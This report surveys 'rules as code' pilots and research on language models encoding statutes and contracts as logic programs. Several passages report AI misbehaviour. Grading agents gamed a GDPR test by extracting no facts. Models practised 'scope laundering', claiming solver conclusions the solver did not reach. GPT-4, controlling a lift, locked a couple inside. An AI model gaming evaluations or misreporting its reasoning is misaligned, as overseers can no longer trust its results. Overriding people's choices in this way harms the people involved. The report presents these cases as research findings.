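In Australia, 13 government agencies built 16 prototypes over 18 months in 2024 and 2025, according to *Rules as Code (RaC)* by GovCMS, the platform that hosts many of the government's websites. Each team wrote its rules in plain English, turned them into questions for the user, and then encoded them in OpenFisca. The trial ended in late 2025, and GovCMS now offers the method as a regular service. The number of prototypes doesn't show whether they give correct answers, but the work often exposed ambiguities and gaps in the policies, according to GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic*.

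GovCMS also advises agencies to make sure their rules are clear before they start. That is sensible for a first project, although agencies often discover that a rule is unclear only when they try to encode it.

### Drafting text and code together

Ambiguities are much easier to fix before a law passes. In early 2018 a team of New Zealand officials spent three weeks testing a method called Better Rules. Policy advisers, legislative drafters and programmers agreed on the concepts a law needs and the decisions it requires, then wrote both text and code from this shared model. They practised on two existing laws, the Holidays Act and the law granting people with low incomes a rebate on local property tax.

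The Holidays Act shows why drafters might want to work with a programmer. It gives employees four weeks of paid leave a year but doesn't specify how many hours make up a week for somebody whose shifts vary, a number that payroll software needs. The officials could point out such gaps but not close them, because only Parliament can amend the Act. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment then ran an online discussion of rules as code among officials, academics and businesses until June 2020. The ministry's *Archived Loomio Forum Discussions* preserves the exchange.

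In 2020 New South Wales tried the approach by publishing a new regulation on raffles, bingo and other community gaming as code alongside the text. A charity could answer questions online to find out which conditions its raffle had to meet. Mohun and Roberts proposed that year that governments generally do the same, but their term "official version" leaves open how much weight a court should give the code.

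### Germany's Law as Code

Germany has one of the most ambitious current plans. In *Law as Code*, a presentation to a conference in Saarbrücken, Schmid (2025), an official at the federal digital ministry, said that legal rules are basically algorithms, which programmers now have to reconstruct from the text, with some loss. The ministry therefore wants to publish code alongside the text, which would remain because people can't discuss law without it, according to Schmid. One method, Rulemapping, turns a provision into a diagram of conditions joined by "and", "or" or "either ... or", much as Layman Allen did in the 1950s. The diagram can help drafters write the provision and officials apply it.

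*Law as Code*, from Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, describes a state-authorised model of conditions, exceptions, time limits and discretionary powers that courts, agencies, companies and citizens could all use. SPRIND compares the model to the statute book and stresses that providing it "neither changes the law nor decides individual cases". But SPRIND also wants the state to determine "with binding effect how our law is to be understood and applied digitally". These two positions are hard to reconcile, because an encoder has to decide what a phrase such as "over 65" means, while a printer of the statute book does not.

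In June 2026 Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) invited bids for software to model rules during law-making. The notice, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026), provides for up to three suppliers over 48 months and at most 4 million euros, including any training and help with the modelling. That is at most a million euros a year on average, which may be enough for pilot projects but not for encoding much of German law.

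A three-year trial involving federal, state and local governments is due to begin in early 2027. *Gesetze als Programmcode* (Hesse, 2026) reports that it will include shared modelling software, a coordination office and courses for officials. Software could use the encoded rules directly where they settle a case clearly, while people will still decide cases that involve discretion.

Excluding discretionary decisions still leaves some hard cases. In a built-up area without a detailed development plan, German law allows a new building if it "fits in" with its surroundings, among other conditions. The official deciding this has no discretion in the legal sense, because courts treat it as a question of law and can fully review the answer. Yet "fits in" is as open-textured as "vehicle". If the trial sorts cases only by whether the official has discretion, it may classify such a rule as ready for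 automation.

Building permits will be an early test. Since October 2025, Thuringia has been trying a system that combines encoded rules with AI in two rural districts, Greiz and Saalfeld-Rudolstadt. According to the ministry, the system has successfully checked several dozen applications. That is too few to show how it handles unusual buildings, and "successfully" could mean that officials agreed with the results or only that the software completed the checks. Austria is at an earlier stage. Its parliament scheduled a vote for 15 October 2026 on whether to ask the government for a report on the idea, according to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026).

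### Do two people encode the same rule?

An official encoding determines which reading of a provision everyone's software will use, which matters more if people encode the same provision differently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained research assistants encode the same sections of the Australian Copyright Act in a defeasible logic with operators for obligation. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the main terms and then worked alone on three other sections.

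*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with eight law students in Dhaka. The researchers trained them in a step-by-step method and divided them into two groups, which encoded some sections under supervision and others independently. The table shows how much of the encodings matched, first as written and then after the researchers had matched up differences in wording or structure:

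| | Terms | Rules | Terms, adjusted | Rules, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, working alone | 4% | 0% | 40% | 17% |
| Australia, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 1% | 85% | 39% |
| Dhaka, working independently | 47% | 18% | 58% | 38% |
| Dhaka, under supervision | 89% | 87% | 98% | 97% |

The zero is less serious than it looks. When one assistant writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another splits it into two, the comparison counts no shared rule, even though both encodings give the same results. None of these percentages measures how often two encodings would decide a case differently.

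Some of the differences affect the law. Section 40(2) lists five matters that must be considered when judging whether copying for research or study is fair, including how much of the work the person copied. Witt and colleagues print three assistants' encodings of this subsection, and only one includes the amount copied. One assistant also left out the obligation to consider the matters. One assistant encoded "research or study" as a single term, although a court had examined the two separately.

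The high agreement in Dhaka is weak evidence that the encodings were right, because both groups had learned from the same teachers. The method's example contains a questionable reading of the Act, which defines copyright "unless the contrary intention appears". That phrase allows the word to have a different meaning in a particular provision, but the example takes a contrary intention to mean that the work has no copyright. Two groups that copied this reading would agree perfectly, but both would probably be wrong.

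The mistakes are easier to see in a study of American bankruptcy law. After Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2022), in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, had reported considerable variation in preliminary results, the full study appeared as Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a program that advises people which debts survive bankruptcy. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The provision covers three kinds of debt:

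- debts from fraud, embezzlement and the like, which survive;
- child support and similar obligations, which survive;
- student loans, which survive unless this would cause "undue hardship".

Courts consider each debt separately. If Dana owes both child support and a student loan, she must keep paying the support but may be able to get rid of the loan. Several programs stopped as soon as the user reported child support, so Dana would never have learned about the hardship exception. Other teams thought people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right, but it was what the text seemed to mean.

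Only two of the fifteen programs handled the three kinds of debt correctly, one from each type of team. The groups are too small to show whether a lawyer helps. The law students mostly understood the provision, but their written outlines often didn't specify what the program should do after each answer. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked the programmer to explain the code and eventually wrote the instructions in "if ... else" form.

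"Undue hardship" caused a different problem. American courts use two tests for it, depending on the region, and none of the nine teams of computer scientists used either. Six of them asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship. The nationality program handled "good character" in much the same way, but a bankrupt debtor would struggle to answer the question about hardship. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests, but in stricter versions than the courts apply.

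The teams were students who had only an afternoon, and a government department would have more time and better checks. The results are still evidence against the assumption that clear provisions are easy to encode, because the teams made errors on a structure that no court disputes. A test case with two kinds of debt would have exposed many of the errors.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering overpaid welfare, applied a rule that was not in the statute. Unemployment benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual income. Unless the person provided other evidence, the system divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

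Suppose Sam was out of work and received benefits from July to December, and then earned 26,000 dollars from January to June. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 dollars a fortnight:

| | Income counted per fortnight on benefits | Overpayment per fortnight | Debt for 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robodebt | 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 | (1,000 − 100) / 2 = 450 | 5,850 |

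The system did the division correctly but used an average where the law required the actual income, an error that most affected people with irregular work. It also shifted the burden of proof. Sam had to find payslips, sometimes from years earlier, to disprove a debt that the government had never established.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It had raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and Witt and colleagues put the value of the class action settlement at more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. This casts doubt on Witt and colleagues' description of the system's legal errors as inadvertent. According to research that Escher and colleagues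 cite, the designers prioritized saving money.

If the government had published its rules beside the statute, any welfare lawyer could have seen a division by 26 next to a section about fortnightly income, and the first court case would probably have come sooner. The government's own lawyers had already found the error but couldn't stop the scheme, so publication would not have helped them.

### Who decides what the law means?

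Early projects largely treated encoding as literal translation. Researchers increasingly see it as interpretation, as *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) explains. This raises a constitutional objection, because courts have the final authority to interpret statutes.

The objection is particularly strong in Australia, where, as Witt and colleagues point out, only courts can conclusively interpret a statute, and they can decide only actual disputes. The government therefore can't ask a court to approve an encoding in advance. Until somebody sues, the programmer's reading applies to everyone who uses the software. Court decisions can also change an established interpretation, as British officials discovered with the word "settled". COHUBICOL warns against treating legal rules as just technical instructions for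 compliance, because they also leave people room to argue about what they require.

Supporters of rules as code reply that agencies already fix interpretations in software that outsiders cannot read. The evidence for this is good. Agencies have used commercial rule engines, such as the one that began at SoftLaw, for decades. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* describes how every organization that runs an American benefits system translates the rules into its own software and repeats the work whenever the rules change. Colorado's system asked food assistance applicants whether they were beggars, although according to Escher and colleagues, no law or supplementary guidance used that term.

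Publishing the code that implements legal rules makes errors in it easier to find. France's tax authority released the source code of its income tax calculator in 2016, after an official commission concluded that citizens could request it. This allowed the researchers who later wrote Mlang to study the code from outside the authority.

The reply is effective against the claim that rules as code creates the problem, but it is a weaker argument for giving the code legal force. An official encoding carries more authority than a contractor's program, so a clerk may be less willing to depart from it, even if the legal text formally remains binding.

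A legislature could make text and code equally authoritative, as Canada does with the English and French versions of its federal statutes. When the two languages differ, Canadian courts look for a meaning they share. This would be harder with code. The English and French versions of a tax law can both leave open whether a gift from a son is income, leaving a court to decide. But a program that adds up every payment into the recipient's account counts the gift as income. A court looking for a shared meaning would tend to adopt the program's answer, because it is the only one both versions allow.

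Code can have official status without being final, as with German wage tax. German law requires the finance ministry to publish a flow chart for calculating the tax that employers deduct from wages, and payroll software follows it. The calculation depends almost entirely on amounts and on categories that the tax office has already assigned to the employee. An employee who thinks the deduction was too high can file a tax return after the end of the year and challenge the resulting assessment in court.

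## Language models translating statutes into logic and code, 2020 to 2026

Official encodings like the German wage-tax chart are expensive to write and maintain by hand. The IRS spent more than two years and $16 million building Direct File, as Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law And Order*. A language model can draft an encoding in minutes, but the draft still has to be checked for errors.

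To translate a provision, someone gives the model its text, a description of the target language and often a worked example. The model returns an encoding. Someone then tests the encoding against the law and may send the failures back to the model for another attempt.

Translated code can run without correctly representing the law. Wiles had an older version of GPT-4 translate four English legal statements, and three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm. Two of the three put an obligation on the wrong people.

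### How to test an encoding

Suppose a model encodes the town's garden rule and turns "over 65" into "66 or older", the reading that the town's lawyer rejected. There are four main ways to look for such a mistake:

| Test | How it could find the mistake | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reference encoding | A program compares the draft with a version the lawyer has approved. | The lawyer's version contains the same mistake. |
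| Sample cases | A 65-year-old with a low income gets a bill for 120 euros instead of 40. | All the sample tenants are 40 or 70. |
| Expert review | The lawyer reads the draft. | The lawyer overlooks one number in hundreds of lines. |
| Several encodings | A solver finds a tenant whom two drafts charge differently. | Every draft has "66 or older". |

Unlike the first two tests, comparing several drafts doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for provisions that nobody has encoded before.

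### Food assistance and Medicaid in seven states

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), by Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman of Georgetown University, describes four early experiments. The rules, from seven American states, covered food assistance (SNAP) and health insurance for people with low incomes (Medicaid). The team used GPT-4o and the free chatbots of 2024, which are far behind current models.

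In the first experiment, the chatbots answered questions about who is eligible. They did better when asked about one condition at a time than when asked for all the conditions at once. In the second, GPT-4o summarized official policy documents. Its summaries were mostly accurate but often left out conditions or included irrelevant ones.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template that listed the rules and left their values blank. Without the official documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but all of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. Giving it the documents largely fixed the problem. The 0% score on income and asset limits therefore reflects the model's recall of figures that change often, and is little evidence of its ability to translate a text.

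The fourth experiment tested translation more directly by having GPT-4o write eligibility code from a policy excerpt. A short prompt produced unusable code, and a detailed one produced partly correct code. The team also tried translating in steps, from the excerpt to a summary, then to an outline of the logic, and finally to code. That code didn't run, and mistakes in one step could carry over into the next.

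### Scoring against a reference

A reference encoding lets researchers score thousands of lines automatically. The SARA tax tests of 2020 already included a handwritten Prolog version of the statute. Anmol Singhal spent two weeks encoding 332 paragraphs of the 13 state data breach laws by hand.

GPT-4o passed most of Singhal and Breaux's tests, but it got only 40% of the paragraphs entirely right on the first attempt. Given three attempts, it got 62% of the paragraphs entirely right at least once, though someone without Singhal's reference would still have to work out which attempt was right.

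The tests also checked labels, such as whether the code marks a sentence as a permission and links it to the right section, rather than legal results. References to other provisions had the lowest accuracy of any label, at about 75%. Maryland law lets a company delay certain notifications if they would impede a criminal investigation, and identifies those notifications only by the numbers of two subsections. If the code loses that reference, a program can't determine which duty the company may postpone.

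Graus had GPT-5.1 write new versions of the Dutch permit portal's decision models, using the legal text and a list of each official model's questions and possible answers. For 58 models, Graus could run both versions on the possible combinations of answers, 13,080 in all, and compare the results. On average, the two versions gave the same result for 51% to 53% of a model's combinations. When only the best of five attempts was counted, a third of the models matched the official version completely.

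Structural similarity to the official model poorly predicted whether a generated model would give the same results. One generated model, on noise from wind turbines, scored 0.85 out of 1 for similarity but gave the official result in only 30% of cases. Another, on alarm systems, scored 0.37 but gave the official result in every case. It had left out steps in the official model that pass an answer along unchanged.

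The share of matching results can also mislead. Another Dutch model determines whether someone planning a wind turbine must notify the authorities first. The answer depends on whether the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, belongs to a wind farm of three or more, and stands in the North Sea. The duty applies in only one of the 16 combinations, the one that covers an ordinary single turbine on land. A program that always answered "no duty" would therefore match the official model in 15 combinations, or 94%, but be wrong about every such turbine.

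The best results so far are on American tax forms. Han and colleagues had models translate the forms and their instructions into Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check proofs. They then tested the code on tax returns prepared by accountants. The first draft of GPT-6's code handled every 2024 return and 95% of the 2025 returns correctly. After a round of repairs based on a separate set of returns, the code handled every return correctly for both years.

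These results don't carry over directly to statutes, because the tax authority has already done much of the interpretation in its forms. The test returns also covered only about 73% of the code's branches, so some of the rarer rules went untested.

References also contain mistakes. Han and colleagues picked 50 lines of the forms at random and had an AI agent compare Claude Opus 5.5's code for each with the reference. The agent had to prove the two equivalent or find a taxpayer for whom they differ. It proved them equivalent for 43 lines. In six of the other seven, Opus had made the mistake. In one of the six, a missing colon kept the program from finding a spouse's date of birth, so the couple lost an exemption for people over 65. In the seventh, the reference wrongly gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

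A reference used to grade encoded legal rules contains its author's interpretation of the law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, therefore checked an encoding against 10,901 statements in which Korean listed companies had reported whether they were small or medium-sized enterprises in a given year. Bae's encoding at first matched 83% to 86% of the statements. It matched 89% to 90% after Bae added a transitional provision, found outside the main text of the law, that let firms keep their old status until March 2018.

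Bae then had four language models write the rules. Giving them the right provisions improved their scores less against the companies' statements than against the reference. A score based on one person's reading can thus make a method look better than it is. But official or corporate practice can also be wrong. Home Office records from the 1990s would have confirmed that Claire's mother was "settled", a reading the courts later rejected.

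### Experts read the encodings

People can judge an encoding without a reference, although they may be generous. According to Graus, reviewers in a 2023 study rated 60% of GPT-4's drafts as equal to or better than human-made versions.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong. One AI agent invented a situation, wrote rules for the relevant GDPR article and extracted the facts. Four others scored the situation, the format, the logic and the law, each out of 100. A sample passed if its average exceeded 70, so it could pass with 90 on the first three and only 20 on the law. Six people selected 120 of the 400 samples that passed and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed the result. Each person read different samples, so the study can't show how often they would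 have disagreed.

In one example that the encoding handles well, Sofia wants to move her data from one fitness app to another, but the company offers her only PDFs and screenshots. Under the encoding, she has a right to the data because she asked for it, the data concerns her, and the company processes it automatically under a contract. The encoding correctly treats the company's refusal as separate from whether she has the right.

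The encoding for another customer, Nina, wrongly makes her right depend on proof of identity. A company may check who she is before it sends the data, but she still has the right in the meantime.

A more serious mistake involves a manufacturer that hires a health service to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets the health service process medical data for this purpose, but the encoding treated the whole programme as a single user of the data, so its rules also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to store the workers' anxiety scores.

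Some agents also manipulated the test. If the expected answer was "no", an agent could answer correctly by extracting no facts at all, because the rules would then fail to prove a "yes".

### Finding the case in dispute

A solver can compare two encodings of a rule even if nobody knows which is right. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model encode each of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translate the code back into English, and encode that English again. A solver then checked whether the two encodings were equivalent. When a rule failed this check, its English version usually differed more from the original than the English versions of rules that passed.

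Passing is weaker evidence because both encodings can contain the same error. If the first encoding turns "over 65" into "66 or older", the English version will probably repeat the mistake, and so will the second encoding.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, instead compared encodings by different models. They explain the method with an invented provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if

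- (a) the retention period has expired;
- (b) the person has requested erasure.

The provision has neither "and" nor "or" between (a) and (b), so two models might encode it differently:

```
b    there is a legal basis
p    the retention period has expired
e    the person has requested erasure

A:   may keep the data  if  b and not (p or e)
B:   may keep the data  if  b and not (p and e)
```

The solver searches for a case in which exactly one of the two encodings lets the organisation keep the data. For example, it might find a case where there is a legal basis, the period has expired, and nobody has requested erasure. The organisation must then delete the data under A but may keep them under B.

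Next, the solver checks whether each fact can be dropped without losing the disagreement. Here it needs all three, but in a provision with thirty conditions, most would usually be irrelevant. It then excludes this case, searches again, and finds the reverse, in which the person has requested erasure but the period is still running. A third search finds no further cases, so the list is complete.

Finally, a language model turns each case into a story with a question that a lawyer can answer without reading any code. For example, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

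### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the GDPR and the AI Act. This produced 90 encodings, which form 360 pairs covering the same provision. Because the models named and divided conditions differently, Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the conditions that meant the same thing.

Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs of encodings that had so few conditions in common that they could hardly disagree, which left 304 pairs. About half of these gave different results in at least one case, with up to 58,283 distinct patterns of disagreement in a single pair. The number of patterns was almost unrelated to how much structure the two encodings shared, with a correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

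This doesn't mean that half the encodings were wrong, because a pair counts as different even if the two encodings disagree only on a case that would never occur in practice. The matching may also contain mistakes, which Vernie and Grabmair could not reliably measure. The models were given only the text of each provision, while a lawyer would also have consulted guidelines and court decisions.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. The ban doesn't cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". One disagreement is about whether the data police use must also be "lawfully acquired".

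Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, exempted any use in law enforcement. Four others, including Claude Opus 4.6, exempted it only if the data had been lawfully acquired. The ninth model's encoding didn't contain this choice. Commentators disagree about the clause too. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission treats law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading.

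The story generated for this case describes a company that sells such a system to police forces. The dispute depends on whether the police obtained their data lawfully, which the story doesn't make clear. A lawyer who reviewed only the story could easily miss this.

### Slips, abstractions and real doubts

Some of the mistakes in these studies are logical errors. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not individually negotiated only if the business had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove that it was negotiated. According to Vernie and Grabmair, either condition is enough. Sample cases and solvers are good at exposing such errors, and models can often fix them when given a failing case.

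Mistakes of abstraction, such as treating the manufacturer and its health service as one party, are harder to find because the logic is sound but the encoding leaves out a distinction that the law makes. Vernie and Grabmair's solver compares only conditions that both encodings contain, so it could miss this mistake even if the other encoding had treated them as separate parties. Someone who knows data protection law has to notice that a party is missing.

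The split over Article 5 reflects a real ambiguity. Scoring against a reference encoding would mark four of the models wrong, depending on which reading its author preferred. It would be more useful to keep both readings, as LegalRuleML allows, and show a lawyer where their results differ.

Comparing encodings doesn't reveal mistakes that they all share. The encodings from Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 differed in how they interpreted the "and", but both included advance drafting in the definition of a term that nobody negotiated. Under the directive, terms drafted in advance always count as not negotiated, but other terms may count too.

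Nine models trained on similar texts may also have more mistakes in common than nine lawyers would, just as the law students in Dhaka could all have learned a questionable reading from their teachers. A sample case could still expose such a mistake if a lawyer had supplied the right answer.

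## Language models, solvers and AI agents that must obey the law, 2023 to 2026

The models that draft encodings can also read the garden rule and Anna's papers and give a fee without writing any code. If the fee is right often enough, the town may see no reason to pay for an encoding.

American tax law offers some of the best evidence on how often that happens. SARA, a set of tests from 2020, contains nine sections of the federal tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases the question is whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes. SARA also includes a hand-written Prolog translation of every section and case, so a solver can calculate the right answers.

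They had also edited the sections to be self-contained and unambiguous, so they had done most of the interpretation before any model received the text. A high score shows that a model can follow clear rules and do the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle terms like "settled" or "undue hardship".

### Three ways to calculate a tax bill

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three methods on the 100 tax bills:

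- The model reads the sections and the case and calculates the tax itself.
- The model translates the sections and the case into Prolog, and a solver calculates the tax.
- The model translates only the case. People have already translated the sections, and the model also sees five similar cases with their handmade translations.

An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If a Prolog program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. The table shows how many of the 100 bills were right, wrong and unanswered:

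| Model | Calculates directly | Translates rules and facts | Translates facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Translating everything helped o3 get 19 more bills right. With GPT-5, translating everything prevented 11 wrong answers but lost 23 right ones. Even when GPT-5's program ran, the result was right only 80% of the time, compared with 76% for direct calculation.

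Hand-encoded rules helped all three models and nearly eliminated the differences between them. GPT-4.1 was the worst at calculating tax directly, but with these rules it did as well as GPT-5. The models then only had to imitate example translations, which takes less reasoning than working out a tax bill. People still had to encode the nine sections of the statute and a set of example cases first.

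Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system would cost per tax return, since some errors cost more than others. An unanswered case costs 270 dollars, the average American's cost of filing. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the excess. If it understates the tax by more than 5,000 dollars or 10% of the tax, whichever is more, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. For a household that owes 20,000 dollars, a bill of 23,000 costs 3,000 dollars, and a bill of 13,000 costs 1,400.

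By this measure, GPT-5 cost 299 dollars per return when it calculated directly, 123 when it translated everything, and 16 with handmade rules. The first figure is slightly higher than the cost of sending every taxpayer to a professional, but its margin of error is 288 dollars. A few huge mistakes can greatly raise such an average, as they probably did for o3, whose direct calculations cost 6,432 dollars per return. The estimates exclude the labour of encoding the statute by hand. They also assign no cost to a small understatement of tax, although the taxpayer would still owe the difference.

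### Altered rules and familiar tests

SARA has been public since 2020, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4's reasoning in 2023, so later models may have seen the cases and their answers during training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models a case in its original wording next to three reworded versions and asking which one came from SARA. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 67% and GPT-4.1 about 31%.

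Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reworded versions, so a model might also have recognized the original by its style. Changing the questions gives better evidence. Kordjamshidi and colleagues altered amounts and dates in the statute, varied the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, and used Prolog to calculate the new answers. The table shows the percentage of tax bills each model got right before and after both changes. When the models used Prolog, they translated only the facts.

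| Model | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 32 | 81 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 | 34 | 90 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 54 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 62 | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |

All six models did worse on the altered bills when they calculated directly, by 6 to 16 points. With Prolog, the results ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 8, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost as much as it did without Prolog. The difference between the two methods was larger on yes-or-no questions about amounts, where GPT-5.2 fell from 96% to 70% when it answered directly but only to 93% with Prolog. Some of that fall may reflect harder questions, because the wrong amounts in the altered cases were off by only 1% to 5%.

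The test's design accounts for part of Prolog's stability. When the researchers changed a threshold in the statute, they also changed it in the handmade rules, so the model's translation of the facts could stay the same. An encoding does have this advantage, since only one line has to change when a legislature raises a threshold, but someone still has to make that change.

Direct reading did better on questions that need no calculation, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. GPT-5 answered 90% of these correctly by reading and 81% with Prolog, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% and 80%. One likely reason is that a translation has to express every fact as one of the 61 types of event that SARA's rules recognize. If the model picks the wrong type, the solver doesn't find the fact it needs.

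These tests only cover models up to late 2025. Translation has improved since then, as GPT-6's code for American tax forms showed, and direct reading has probably improved too.

### Solver results without a solver

Real contracts are harder than SARA because nobody has cleaned up the wording. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used clauses from confidentiality agreements in *Know Your Limits*. A model had to decide whether each clause implied a given statement, contradicted it or left it open.

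Suppose an agreement lets a company use confidential information solely for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it. Strictly speaking, this doesn't imply that the company is limited to the purposes the agreement states, because the agreement may not state the purpose at all, though a lawyer would probably say that it does. When Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing collection of such examples by the strict standard, they changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "open". Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples.

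The researchers then tried several methods with five models. In the simplest, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the clause and the statement into logic and reported what a solver would conclude. In a third, the researchers ran an actual solver on the model's translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time with the first method, 83% with the second and 75% with the third. For Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model, the figures were 65%, 69% and 48%.

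For all five models, the solver result the model reported was right more often than the solver's actual result, because the model had the original clause and could make up for gaps in its translation. But the model often reported that its formulas settled the question when the solver, given the same formulas, found it open. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its frequency ranged from 15.3% with OpenAI's open-weight GPT model to 52.5% with Qwen2.5 (28.6% if translations that would not run are excluded).

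An auditor checking such a decision would be reading formulas that had not produced it. Ordinary software can prevent this by running the solver itself and passing on the result, but it can't repair a bad translation, because a solver processes added rules in the same way as those from the original text. One clause only required the parties to return materials on request, and the model's translation added permissions and duties that weren't in the clause.

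### The case for reading the law directly

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse to break the law even when the person or agency they work for orders it. In their view, a model can read the law as written, search for amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases, so programmers no longer have to hard-code a few rules into such a system, as many earlier scholars assumed they would.

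Their proposal depends on models understanding legal text well enough. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. But a good exam answer can argue both sides, while an agent has to decide whether to act. GPT-5's rate of 24 wrong answers in 100 is too high for an agent that decides a thousand cases a day. The premise was doubtful in 2025 but becomes more plausible with each generation of models.

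A better argument for having agents read the law directly is that it avoids the work of encoding it, at least when an agent has to comply with a wide range of laws. An agent that writes emails, signs contracts and screens job applicants could break thousands of different provisions, most of which it will rarely encounter, and nobody is going to encode them all for it. Reading the law directly also reduces maintenance. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in the design of AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that legislatures and courts update the law through their existing procedures, so the standard for the system's conduct changes with it. The tests of whether a system complies would still need regular updates.

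The cost argument is weaker for rules that an agent applies every day, because the same models also make encodings cheaper. Jurayj and colleagues expect that improving models could eventually translate entire legal systems in advance. If a model can write a correct program for the garden fee, the town has little reason to have it reread the bylaw for every tenant.

Open texture is the oldest objection to encodings, and language models strengthen it because a model can at least consider a case that nobody foresaw. Some evidence suggests that models' judgments resemble ordinary people's. The workshop report describes a study in which both jurors and language models, when deciding whether somebody was negligent, gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to what it would have cost.

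This resemblance is useful, but it doesn't give a model's answer any authority. In 2022 a model could reasonably have told Claire that her mother had been settled, but the High Court's reasoning a few months later implied the opposite. An encoding that leaves the user to decide whether someone was "settled" at least makes that decision visible, whereas a model can make it mid-paragraph without anyone noticing.

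### The case for keeping an encoding

Somebody who loses a benefit or pays a fine should be able to find out which rule led to the result. When a Prolog program is used, the solver records the steps that produced the answer. A language model's written reasoning may not match the steps that produced its answer, as Jurayj and colleagues point out, and scope laundering is a good example of what can go wrong. The solver's record starts from the model's translation of the facts, so it can't show that the translation was right, but a person can check a short list of facts against the file.

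An encoding also gives the same answer to everyone with the same facts, while rules in ordinary language leave a model more room for interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues put GPT-4 in control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety. Later it let them out because further confinement might do more harm than good.

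He and colleagues then used 5,000 situations from real chatbot conversations to test whether a panel of models gave the same judgment about whether somebody had complied with a rule. The models agreed more often when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or gave instructions for interpreting them. Rewriting a rule until every model interprets it the same way partly formalizes it, because somebody chooses among its possible meanings in advance, though in English instead of code.

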